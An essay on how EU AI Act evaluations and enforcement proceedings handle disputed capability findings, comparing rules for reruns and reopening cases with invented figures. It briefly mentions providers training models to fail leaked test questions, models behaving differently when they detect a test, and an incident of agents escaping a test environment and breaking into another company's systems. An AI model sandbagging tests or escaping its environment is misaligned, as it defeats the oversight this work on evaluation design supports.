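The Commission published a draft in March 2026 and invited comments. PPC Land (2026), a news site that covers digital advertising, described the text in detail. Two responses show where industry and safety groups disagree. CCIA Europe, a trade association of technology companies, submitted *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026). Uuk wrote *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI.

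| Issue | Draft | CCIA Europe | Future of Life Institute (Uuk) | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of the Commission's access | Commission may have logging disabled and removed | Keep the logs | Supports disabling them | Commission may have logging disabled |
| Minimum time to reply | 14 days | Four weeks, or up to two months in complex cases | No position | 21 days |
| Length of reply | 50 pages | Allow exceptions | No position | 50 pages |
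| Reopening closed cases | "At any time" | Only on significant new evidence | No position | Possible, but without the words "at any time" |
| Interim measures | Before proceedings open | Delete them | Supports them, and wants them available later too | Before proceedings open |
| Objecting to an expert | No formal right | Add one | Wants compromised experts removed | Provider may submit observations |

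Uuk argues that providers could use logs to monitor the Commission's tests and adapt the model's behaviour. CCIA Europe replies that logs record who has had access to a model, that the Act requires strong cybersecurity, and that other regulators may require logs too. It suggests controlled test environments and confidentiality commitments instead.

Both have a point. A provider that sees the test questions can train its model to fail them, which would make a later retest unreliable. But the same logs would let a provider show that the Commission had tested the wrong version or helped the model at a critical moment. The final text keeps the Commission's power and makes a small concession by dropping the reference to removing logging measures.

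CCIA Europe and Uuk also focus on different time limits. CCIA Europe wants providers to have more time to reply. Uuk does not discuss the reply but asks for longer evaluations, because thorough testing takes time and models may behave differently when they detect a test. He also wants explicit access to versions of a model without its safety mitigations. The final text does not mention such versions, though employee-level access should normally include them.

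CCIA Europe also argues that interim measures go beyond the Act and that the Commission cannot give itself new powers in an implementing regulation. The Commission kept the interim measures, so a provider that faces one could be expected to make this argument in court. PPC Land reports that AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, also objected that providers cannot contest the terms of access before they must comply. The final text does not add a way to do so.

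### When the Commission finds what the provider denies

In a hypothetical case under these rules, a provider's safety policy requires extra safeguards if its model succeeds at a simulated network attack at least 20% of the time. The provider runs the test 60 times without a success and reports that the model is below the threshold. The AI Office then obtains the weights, has logging disabled, fine-tunes the model and tests it in its own harness. It records 24 successes in 60 runs, or 40%.

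Suppose the Commission proposes to request new safeguards under Article 93 and gives the provider ten working days to respond. The provider sends 500 more runs of its original test, all of which the model fails. These runs do not contradict the Commission's finding, so the provider should instead ask for the tested version, the harness, the fine-tuning data and the transcripts. The Commission must state its exact grounds, but it might consider a description of the test and its results sufficient.

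The provider refuses to add the safeguards, and the Commission opens proceedings to fine it. The Commission's preliminary findings mention the transcripts, so the provider can now read them. In 18 of the 24 successful runs, the model had used a password that the evaluators had accidentally left in a setup file.

The success rate is 10% (6 of 60) if those runs count as failures and 14% (6 of 42) if they are discarded. Both rates are below 20%, but 6 successes in 42 runs are compatible, at the 95% level, with a true rate as high as 28%. The provider has therefore removed the support for the positive finding but has not established a negative one.

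To seek new safeguards, the Commission still needs a serious and substantiated concern, and six genuine successes might support one. Removing the password and running the test again would be wise. If the provider were instead arguing that the model should escape classification, it would have the burden of proof and would probably lose.

The provider could argue against a fine on the ground that the Commission had no sound basis for requesting the measure. That argument would be risky because the provider ignored the request before it knew about the password. If the Commission fined it anyway, the Court of Justice could cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Under Article 101, this full power applies only to decisions that set a fine, not to a recall under Article 93.

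If the transcripts had been clean, the provider might have accepted the 40% and still denied that its own assessment was negligent, arguing that no realistic misuser could have fine-tuned the model. More runs would not answer that argument, so the Commission would need evidence about misusers.

### When better elicitation follows a closed case

In the opposite case, the Commission opens proceedings because it suspects that a provider assessed its model badly. The AI Office tests the model through an ordinary programming interface, finds nothing and closes the case. Eight months later, it retests the model with a better harness, and the model succeeds at the attack.

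The regulation allows the Commission to reopen a closed case, "including" in these situations:

- measures that it requested have not worked, or the provider has broken binding commitments
- the decision to close relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information
- the systemic risks that the model poses at EU level have changed significantly

Better elicitation is not among the grounds for reopening a case. If someone published a more effective harness after the case closed, the Commission could argue that the risk had changed, because attackers could now do more with the same model. This would be harder to argue if the harness had already been available and the AI Office had not tried it, because only the Commission's knowledge would have changed.

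The second ground may fit better. If the provider had exaggerated its elicitation work, the information was misleading. Even if the provider was honest, its file was arguably "incomplete" if it contained only weak tests, though a provider would reply that every file is incomplete in that sense. The Commission could also point to the word "including", which means that the list is not exhaustive.

CCIA Europe's stricter rule would probably not have changed the outcome, because a model's success where it had always failed is significant new evidence by any ordinary standard. The rule would mainly have prevented the Commission from reopening a case to re-examine the same evidence.

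The Commission can deal with the danger without reopening the case, because its powers to evaluate the model (Article 92) and request measures (Article 93) do not depend on open proceedings. It needs to reopen the case only to impose a fine, and then it has to show a breach. The provider could answer that the AI Office had missed the capability too, which is good evidence that missing it was not negligent.

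The Commission also has to act within five years of the conduct, or of its end if it continued. Some steps, such as a request for access to the model, restart the five years. The Commission cannot fine a provider after ten years, not counting time spent in court.

### Enforcement by December 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over model providers took effect on 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and to use its formal powers if the dialogues fall short.

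It made its first formal requests for information within the month. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had received them, but a law-firm article on Mondaq dates them to 29 August. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for digital policy. *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (Boursorama, 2026) reports that she posted about enforcing the Act that weekend.

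Accounts also differ on how the requests were divided between copyright and safety. Mondaq describes more than 30 requests about copyright and training data, plus a separate set about safety. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen said in October that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety and about twenty had received questions about copyright. Her figures fit the total of just over 30 better. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies.

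The safety requests covered independent external evaluations, security and monitoring. Virkkunen said the Commission had also sent the companies guidance on how to conduct these evaluations. She was still assessing the replies on 9 October, according to Anews' *EU tech chief says bloc well equipped to fend off rogue AI* (2026). The article gives the maximum fine as 7% of turnover, but Article 101 caps fines for model providers at 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

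The Commission is also preparing to test models itself. In September it was building its own secure test environments and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Even with full access to the weights, a regulator needs people who can build a better harness than the provider's, and the Commission's staff is small for that job. Before the powers took effect, only 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to the title of Pisonero Hernández's report, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

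It may get some of them from outside. In its *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026, the Commission announced a January 2027 online workshop on *embedded evaluations*, in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a provider's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The AI Office wants advice on how long evaluators should stay, what they may publish and how to resolve disputes about the scope of their work. Embedded evaluators could watch a developer elicit its model's capabilities instead of reconstructing the procedure from a report. The workshop does not yet give anyone a right of access.

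As of early December 2026, no Article 92 evaluation appears to be publicly known. One could be under way unannounced, because the regulation does not require the Commission to announce an evaluation or publish its results. Uuk had asked for published summaries, but the final text does not provide for them.

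## How rights to rerun an evaluation could be designed

No rule in the EU expressly lets a provider have the Commission's test repeated. The earlier disputes suggest some of what such a right would have to include, because the challengers needed different things and did not always have them.

| Finding | Who contested it | What a challenger needed |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's low scores for GPT-4 Turbo on hacking tasks | Google's Project Zero | The tasks and access to the model, both of which it had |
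| ARC Prize's low score for GPT-5.6 Sol on puzzle games | OpenAI, the model's developer | Agreement on which harnesses count |
| OpenAI's high score for o3 on FrontierMath | Epoch AI, which built the benchmark | The December version of the model, with OpenAI's harness and budget |
| METR's recorded successes for GPT-5.6 Sol | METR itself | Transcripts, and a rule for counting runs with cheating |
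| OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss was below High in biology | Open to anyone, because the weights are public | Skill and computing power for a stronger retest, but OpenAI's private data to check its procedure |
| The US government's concern about a bypass of an Anthropic model's safeguards | Anthropic | A shared measure of how much the bypass added |

Contesting a low score required access to the model and freedom to choose a method, while contesting a high score required exact copies of things only the original tester had, such as the model version, the harness and the transcripts. A general right to "retest" would therefore help people dispute negative findings but do little to help them dispute positive ones.

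In the dispute over Anthropic's models, the government and the developer had no agreed procedure and, according to Riegler and colleagues, improvised under time pressure. Access returned after about three weeks, once researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had judged the safeguards "extraordinarily strong". That judgement did not establish how much the bypass had added.

### Replies, replication and disputes in recent proposals

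Recent proposals for outside scrutiny of AI developers cover responding to a finding in much more detail than repeating a test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) would let a company correct factual errors in an auditor's draft, supply evidence that the auditor missed and respond to preliminary conclusions. The auditor would record the responses and, where appropriate, include them in the final record. Unresolved disputes could go to arbitration, as long as this did not seriously delay the audit.

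Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to document their work well enough for another auditor to reproduce the key steps. They suggest that an oversight body could check an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with equivalent access. That would be a real replication, but it is meant to check the auditor's quality, and their passage on fairness and disputes does not give the developer a way to demand one. They also exempt evaluation techniques unique to one auditor. In a dispute over a positive finding, this exemption could cover the technique the developer needs to see.

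*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) considers evaluators who work inside a developer's offices with access like an employee's. In the arrangements it discusses, the developer has a limited time to point out factual errors and request redactions. The evaluators keep editorial control and may publish unresolved disagreements alongside the findings.

Charnock and colleagues discuss reruns as something that evaluators need time for. An assessment without a fixed end date lets evaluators debug and repeat their tests. It also invites arguments about when the evidence is sufficient, so they suggest setting completion criteria in advance, with either a maximum length or a rule that both sides must agree to an extension. The maximum length seems safer, because the agreement rule lets the developer end the search just as the evaluators begin to find something.

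In one recent case, investigators' extra time depended on the developer's agreement. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, investigated a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators had planned two days at OpenAI's offices but got six because OpenAI agreed to two more visits. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) lists further limits on the investigation: three researchers, seven questions agreed in advance, and no way to query the main model involved. The paper itself measures how an auditor's resources affect an audit's success. None of the seven steps in its framework involves a reply from the developer or a replication.

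### Illinois and the FRONTIER bill

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, these developers must hire an outside auditor every year. If a developer has not substantially complied with the law (SB 315), the auditor must explain each deviation. The developer has 30 days from receiving the auditor's report to publish a redacted copy.

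DLA Piper (2026) quotes the statute as requiring an audit of "compliance" with its section on frontier AI frameworks, in which developers describe how they handle catastrophic risks. The audit does not determine what a model can do, but an auditor could report that a developer had skipped a test it had promised to run. A dispute about elicitation would probably arise only if the developer had promised a certain standard of elicitation in its framework and the auditor thought it had fallen short.

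Some of the law's provisions would still be useful in a dispute about a test. Wilson Sonsini reports that the auditor must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. Developers must also keep unredacted information for five years, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. But that requirement may not cover the tested version of the model.

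The official summary on LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists rules on access, reporting, retention and publication of audit results. It mentions neither a right to reply nor a retest, but it covers the whole audit in one sentence and could easily have left out either. Since the developer publishes the redacted report, it can presumably publish a reply too.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, could have more direct consequences. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it as pending in committee in September. Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that it would require independent audits of large developers. According to PolicyRisk, it would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or limit a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. If the Secretary acted based on a capability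 test, the developer would want a quick rerun. It is unclear from PolicyRisk's summary whether the bill provides for one.

### Comparing the rules

A simple model with invented figures shows what different rules would do. Suppose that a regulator's campaign of testing detects a capability in 70% of the models that have it, and reports it in 3% of the models that lack it. Four rules could modify the regulator's result:

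- **Agreement:** a positive finding stands only if the developer's own, weaker test agrees. That test detects the capability in 40% of the models that have it and has the same 3% false-positive rate.
- **Rerun:** the developer may have the regulator's procedure rerun on fresh tasks. The rerun confirms 95% of true positives and 10% of false ones.
- **Second campaign:** after a negative finding, the regulator may run another campaign, which finds half of the capabilities that the first one missed.
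- **Combined:** the regulator may run a second campaign, and the developer may have any positive finding rerun.

The table assumes developers always use their right to a rerun. Its last two columns apply the rates to 1,000 models, of which 100 have the capability.

| Rule | Detection | False positives | Capable models missed | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's first result stands | 70% | 3% | 30 | 27 |
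| Agreement | 28% | 0.09% | 72 | 0.8 |
| Rerun | 66.5% | 0.3% | 33.5 | 2.7 |
| Second campaign | 85% | 5.9% | 15 | 53.2 |
| Combined | 80.8% | 0.6% | 19.3 | 5.3 |

Most of these figures come from multiplying two rates. Under the agreement rule, for example, detection is 70% of 40%, or 28%. The second campaign detects half of the 30% that the first missed, which raises detection from 70% to 85%, but it also gives the regulator another 3% chance of flagging each harmless model it first cleared.

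The agreement rule wrongly flags about two fewer harmless models than the rerun rule, but it misses 38 or 39 more dangerous ones. It would be the better choice only if a false positive were about twenty times as bad as a missed capability. The combined rule finds more of the dangerous models than the regulator's first result does, and flags fewer of the harmless ones.

The agreement rule's 28% detection rate is based on the assumption that the two tests succeed independently. In practice, both will tend to find the easy cases. At the extreme, the developer's test would find only capabilities that the regulator's campaign also finds, and detection would be 40%, still far below the rerun rule's 66.5%. The tests' false positives may also coincide. If the same leaked answers cause false positives in both tests every time, requiring both tests to agree removes none of them, and the rate stays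 at 3%.

The rerun rule depends on a more doubtful assumption, that fresh tasks expose 90% of false positives. Fresh tasks work well for exposing scores that were high by luck, but a faulty grader will repeat its mistakes on them. Riegler and colleagues had small models send 225 attacks to Claude Sonnet 4. An automated grader counted 40% of the attacks as successful, often because it mistook a well-structured refusal for compliance. A person who read all of those responses found no usable harmful content. Fresh attacks with the same grader would probably have given a similar score.

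If half of the regulator's false positives come from luck and half from lasting faults, a rerun might confirm 5% of the first group and 95% of the second. The false-positive rate under the rerun rule would then be 1.5%, five times the figure in the table. If the developer could also read the transcripts and prove four out of five of the lasting faults, the rate would fall to about 0.4%. A developer therefore needs to be able to challenge whether the recorded successes are valid, as well as have the procedure rerun.

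### Who may demand a rerun, and on what grounds

The combined rule gives each side what it needs if it also includes a right to challenge validity. A developer may contest a positive finding by showing that the recorded successes are invalid or by having the regulator's procedure rerun. A regulator may reopen a negative finding with stronger elicitation, within a budget it declares beforehand. None of the proposals above sets out this pair of rights. The details are inferences from the cases and the arithmetic, except where a named paper proposes them.

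The developer is the natural party to demand a rerun after a positive finding, since it has to pay for the safeguards. But anyone might discover a procedure that refutes a negative finding, as Google's team did with Meta's tasks. Independent evaluators and rival companies should be able to submit such a procedure to the regulator, which would run it. A rival could abuse a right to demand new searches, but a rule that requires it to submit a procedure that already works would be harder to abuse.

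Developers should not have to give a reason for their first rerun, because a transcript does not show whether the result was due to luck. If they challenge the validity of a finding, they should name the fault, such as a leaked answer, and identify the affected runs. A regulator that wants to reopen a negative finding should likewise say what has changed. It might have a better harness or new fine-tuning data, or an incident might suggest that the first evaluation missed something.

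A rerun cannot settle an objection like the one Anthropic raised in June 2026, that public tools can already do the same thing. That objection concerns whether restricting the model would reduce the danger, not whether the model has the capability. Riegler and colleagues report that Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for such cases. A bypass scores zero if a public tool can produce an equivalent result in a reasonable time, with an equivalent harness and no extra expert help. A regulator could use a similar scale when deciding on safeguards, after the finding is settled.

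### Procedure, budget and model version

A same-procedure rerun should change only the tasks and the random seeds. For this, the regulator would have to store a complete copy of its procedure before announcing the finding. In the RAND working paper *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) list most of what the copy should contain: the input and output data, the seeds, the code, and a description of the elicitation methods and computing environment. They also recommend software that lets one institution run another's evaluation with little extra engineering.

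The two sides should agree on the number of tasks and the pass mark before the rerun starts. Brundage and colleagues recommend registering evaluation protocols in advance, so that auditors cannot adjust the criteria to fit the results. The rerun need not include many tasks. Suppose a model succeeds on 65% of tasks if it has the capability and 40% if it does not, and the pass mark is 21 successes out of 40. A capable model would pass about 96% of the time and an incapable one about 7%. If the two success rates were closer together, the rerun would need more tasks.

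The rerun's score alone should decide the matter. A regulator's best result after a long search is partly luck, and averaging it with the rerun's score would bring that luck back into the decision.

Stronger elicitation needs a budget that covers more than computing power. Goyal and colleagues varied an auditor's access to a model, the number of queries and the computing power of its detection method. They tested three tasks: estimating how unequally small classifiers treat two groups, detecting when a developer has substituted a false answer for the model's real one, and detecting lies by four large language models. Data and computing power mattered most for measuring unequal treatment, while access to the model's internal activity was decisive for detecting substituted answers. In some cases, an auditor could make up for limited access with more data or computing power.

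None of those jobs involved eliciting a dangerous capability, so the amount of one resource needed to replace another may be very different in a real dispute. But the results suggest that a regulator should declare all its resources, including staff time, number of harnesses, fine-tuning data and level of access. Under a cap on computing power alone, a regulator with access to the weights could search much more thoroughly than one limited to prompts.

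Someone also has to preserve the exact model version, because a name such as o3 or GPT-5.6 Sol can cover more than one. The developer could keep a sealed copy of the weights and settings and give the regulator a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that would reveal any later change. This avoids sending the weights elsewhere, where they could be stolen. The developer should have to keep the copy for as long as either side can reopen the finding. If it loses the copy, it should forfeit its right to a rerun, since it could otherwise escape a positive finding by deleting the model.

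### Transcripts, tasks and costs

A developer needs the transcripts to check whether the model took shortcuts, but the transcripts reveal the tasks. Brundage and colleagues want companies to commit not to view, keep or train on evaluation inputs and outputs without the auditor's consent. In a dispute over a positive finding, the auditor should normally let the developer view the transcripts of the successful runs. The regulator would then retire those tasks and hold back others for the rerun.

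In biology, the tasks and answers may be dangerous to circulate. Outside experts could read them on the developer's behalf, much as they read the restricted part of the Commission's file. Unlike under the Commission's rules, these experts should be able to put specific questions to the developer's engineers through the regulator. The developer should also get some of the failed runs, or at least be told how many there were and how many procedures produced them.

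If reruns were free, a developer would demand one every time, hoping that a true positive would be among the 5% that fail the rerun by chance. A fee that the regulator refunds only if the rerun overturns the finding would discourage this. If developers contested every false positive but only half of the true ones, detection under the rerun rule would rise from 66.5% to about 68%, with no increase in false positives. The fee should depend on the developer's revenue, since an amount trivial to OpenAI could stop a small company from contesting anything.

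Evaluators' pay must not depend on the outcome of the test. Brundage and colleagues ask for this, and Illinois requires it of auditors, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. So the developer should pay its fee to the regulator, not to whoever runs the test. The regulator should pay for the testing campaigns it starts, which would also give it a reason to stop when further work seems unlikely to find anything.

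### Safeguards during a dispute, and final results

While a developer contests a positive finding, the regulator should be able to require safeguards that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as filters or limits on who can use the dangerous functions. A recall should normally wait for the rerun. The rerun needs a short deadline, because even three weeks is a long time for a company whose customers cannot use its product. If the regulator misses the deadline, the interim safeguards should lapse unless it can show the delay was the developer's fault.

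Reopening a negative finding should not by itself restrict a model that is already on sale, because the regulator has only said that it will look again. But nobody can reverse the publication of a model's weights, so a developer that plans to publish them should first give the regulator time to test the model with stronger elicitation.

A positive finding could become final when the rerun confirms it or when the developer lets the deadline pass. But if someone later discovers that the model had copied its answers, the developer should still be able to reopen the finding, without the kind of waiting period that applies to designations in the EU.

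A finding that a capability is absent can be final only in a legal sense. The regulator could promise not to reopen it for a year unless a substantially better method appears, an incident occurs or the developer turns out to have misreported its tests. Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for audits, in which each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and would lapse or go to review when one of them changed. Their examples do not include the arrival of a new elicitation method, but it would be a natural addition.

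### Unlimited attempts, unrealistic methods and leaked tasks

Developers could reasonably object that a regulator with unlimited attempts will eventually get the result it wants. In the model, ten independent campaigns would flag about 26% of harmless models, because false positives accumulate. Requiring each positive to pass a rerun cuts that to about 3%, which is no worse than a single campaign with no rerun. A declared budget limits the number of attempts, and the regulator could also raise the pass mark with each new campaign. It should publish the number of campaigns either way.

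The regulator might also use elicitation that no attacker would attempt, or a harness that performs most of the task itself. Riegler and colleagues built a system around a very small model, and it found all nine flaws they had planted in a program. When they removed the hand-made parts, including a collection of ready-made exploits, the model triggered none. A regulator that credited the model with the full score would have greatly overstated its capability.

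The developer should be able to demand a control run of the harness with a model known to lack the capability, rather than a rerun of the full system, which would have found the nine flaws again. A control run can't show whether a procedure is realistic, so the regulator should also have to name the attacker it has in mind and explain how that attacker could get the same tools, data and access. The developer should be able to contest that explanation in writing.

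Leaked tasks can raise a score if the model has learned the answers, or lower it if the developer has trained the model to fail them. Fresh tasks prevent both, but they may be easier or harder than the old ones. The regulator can check this by running a reference model on both sets. It can also hide marked text in its tasks, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, to help detect later whether a developer trained on them. These precautions cost money, and few people in fields such as biology are qualified to write good tasks, which is one reason to give a developer one rerun rather than five.

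### Permanent uncertainty for developers

The hardest objection to answer seems to be that a developer could never be sure its model was safe from a new finding. A company might build a business on a model that the regulator then restricts two years later because somebody has invented a better harness. Investors would dislike this, and a developer might decide that careful testing was pointless if the results were never final.

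A year of protection helps developers plan, and so does a rule that a new finding leads to safeguards from then on, with no fine for past conduct unless the developer's testing was careless by the standards of its time. A record of thorough testing would then protect a developer from the fine.

Some uncertainty would remain, but it comes from attackers, who will use the better harness whether or not the regulator may test with it. If the law barred the regulator from retesting, the developer would have more certainty and the public would bear the risk. The exception for better methods therefore has to stay, even though it weakens the promise of a year without retests.

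### The case for symmetric rights

Developers could also argue that both sides should have the same rights. Under the combined rule, a regulator that fails to find a capability may try a stronger method, while a developer that loses gets one rerun of a procedure it did not choose. This looks unfair, which matters if the regulator wants companies to cooperate. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, draws on research showing that people accept adverse decisions more readily when the authority explains them and seems neutral. He calls for an impartial second look with published timelines and access for reviewers. His subject is the power of AI systems over people, but companies facing a regulator may react similarly.

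Most of what Abiri asks for can apply equally to both sides. They can have the same deadlines, the same access to each other's records and the same duty to register a test before running it. The regulator should also be able to demand a rerun of a developer's negative finding under the same procedure. If a developer reports 60 failures and the regulator gets 15 successes from the same procedure, the original report was wrong or the two sides were testing different things.

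The law could even let the developer try stronger elicitation of its own to challenge a positive finding. Another failure to elicit the capability would not contradict the regulator's success, so this right would do harm only if the law treated that failure as a refutation. The rule would then become the agreement rule, and detection in the model would fall from 70% to 28%. Equal rights to test are compatible with the asymmetry as long as the law does not give every failed test equal weight.

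### The case for a neutral evaluator

A neutral evaluator could conduct the rerun instead of the developer or the regulator. It would hold the unused tasks so that the developer could not train on them, and it would run the test so that the regulator could not quietly help the model. It could also rule on whether a shortcut invalidates a success, so the regulator would not have to judge its own finding. The second auditor in Brundage and colleagues' proposal could do this work if the developer had a right to call for one.

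Finding such an evaluator may be difficult. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there are few technical experts and that many of them own shares in AI companies. They warn that other industries have had recurring problems when companies chose their own auditors. The regulator should not choose alone either, since an evaluator that hoped for more work might hesitate to overturn the regulator's findings. One solution would be to draw the evaluator at random from an accredited list, after removing anyone with a conflict of interest.

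The evaluator's instructions matter as much as its independence. An evaluator that designs its own test, with less time than the regulator had, might detect only 40% of the capabilities that the regulator correctly found. If a finding of presence stands only when the evaluator agrees, detection again falls to 28%, even if everyone acts in good faith. If the evaluator instead runs the regulator's procedure on fresh tasks, detection is 66.5%. A neutral evaluator should therefore be free to judge whether the recorded successes are valid, but it should not replace the regulator's procedure with a weaker one of its own.
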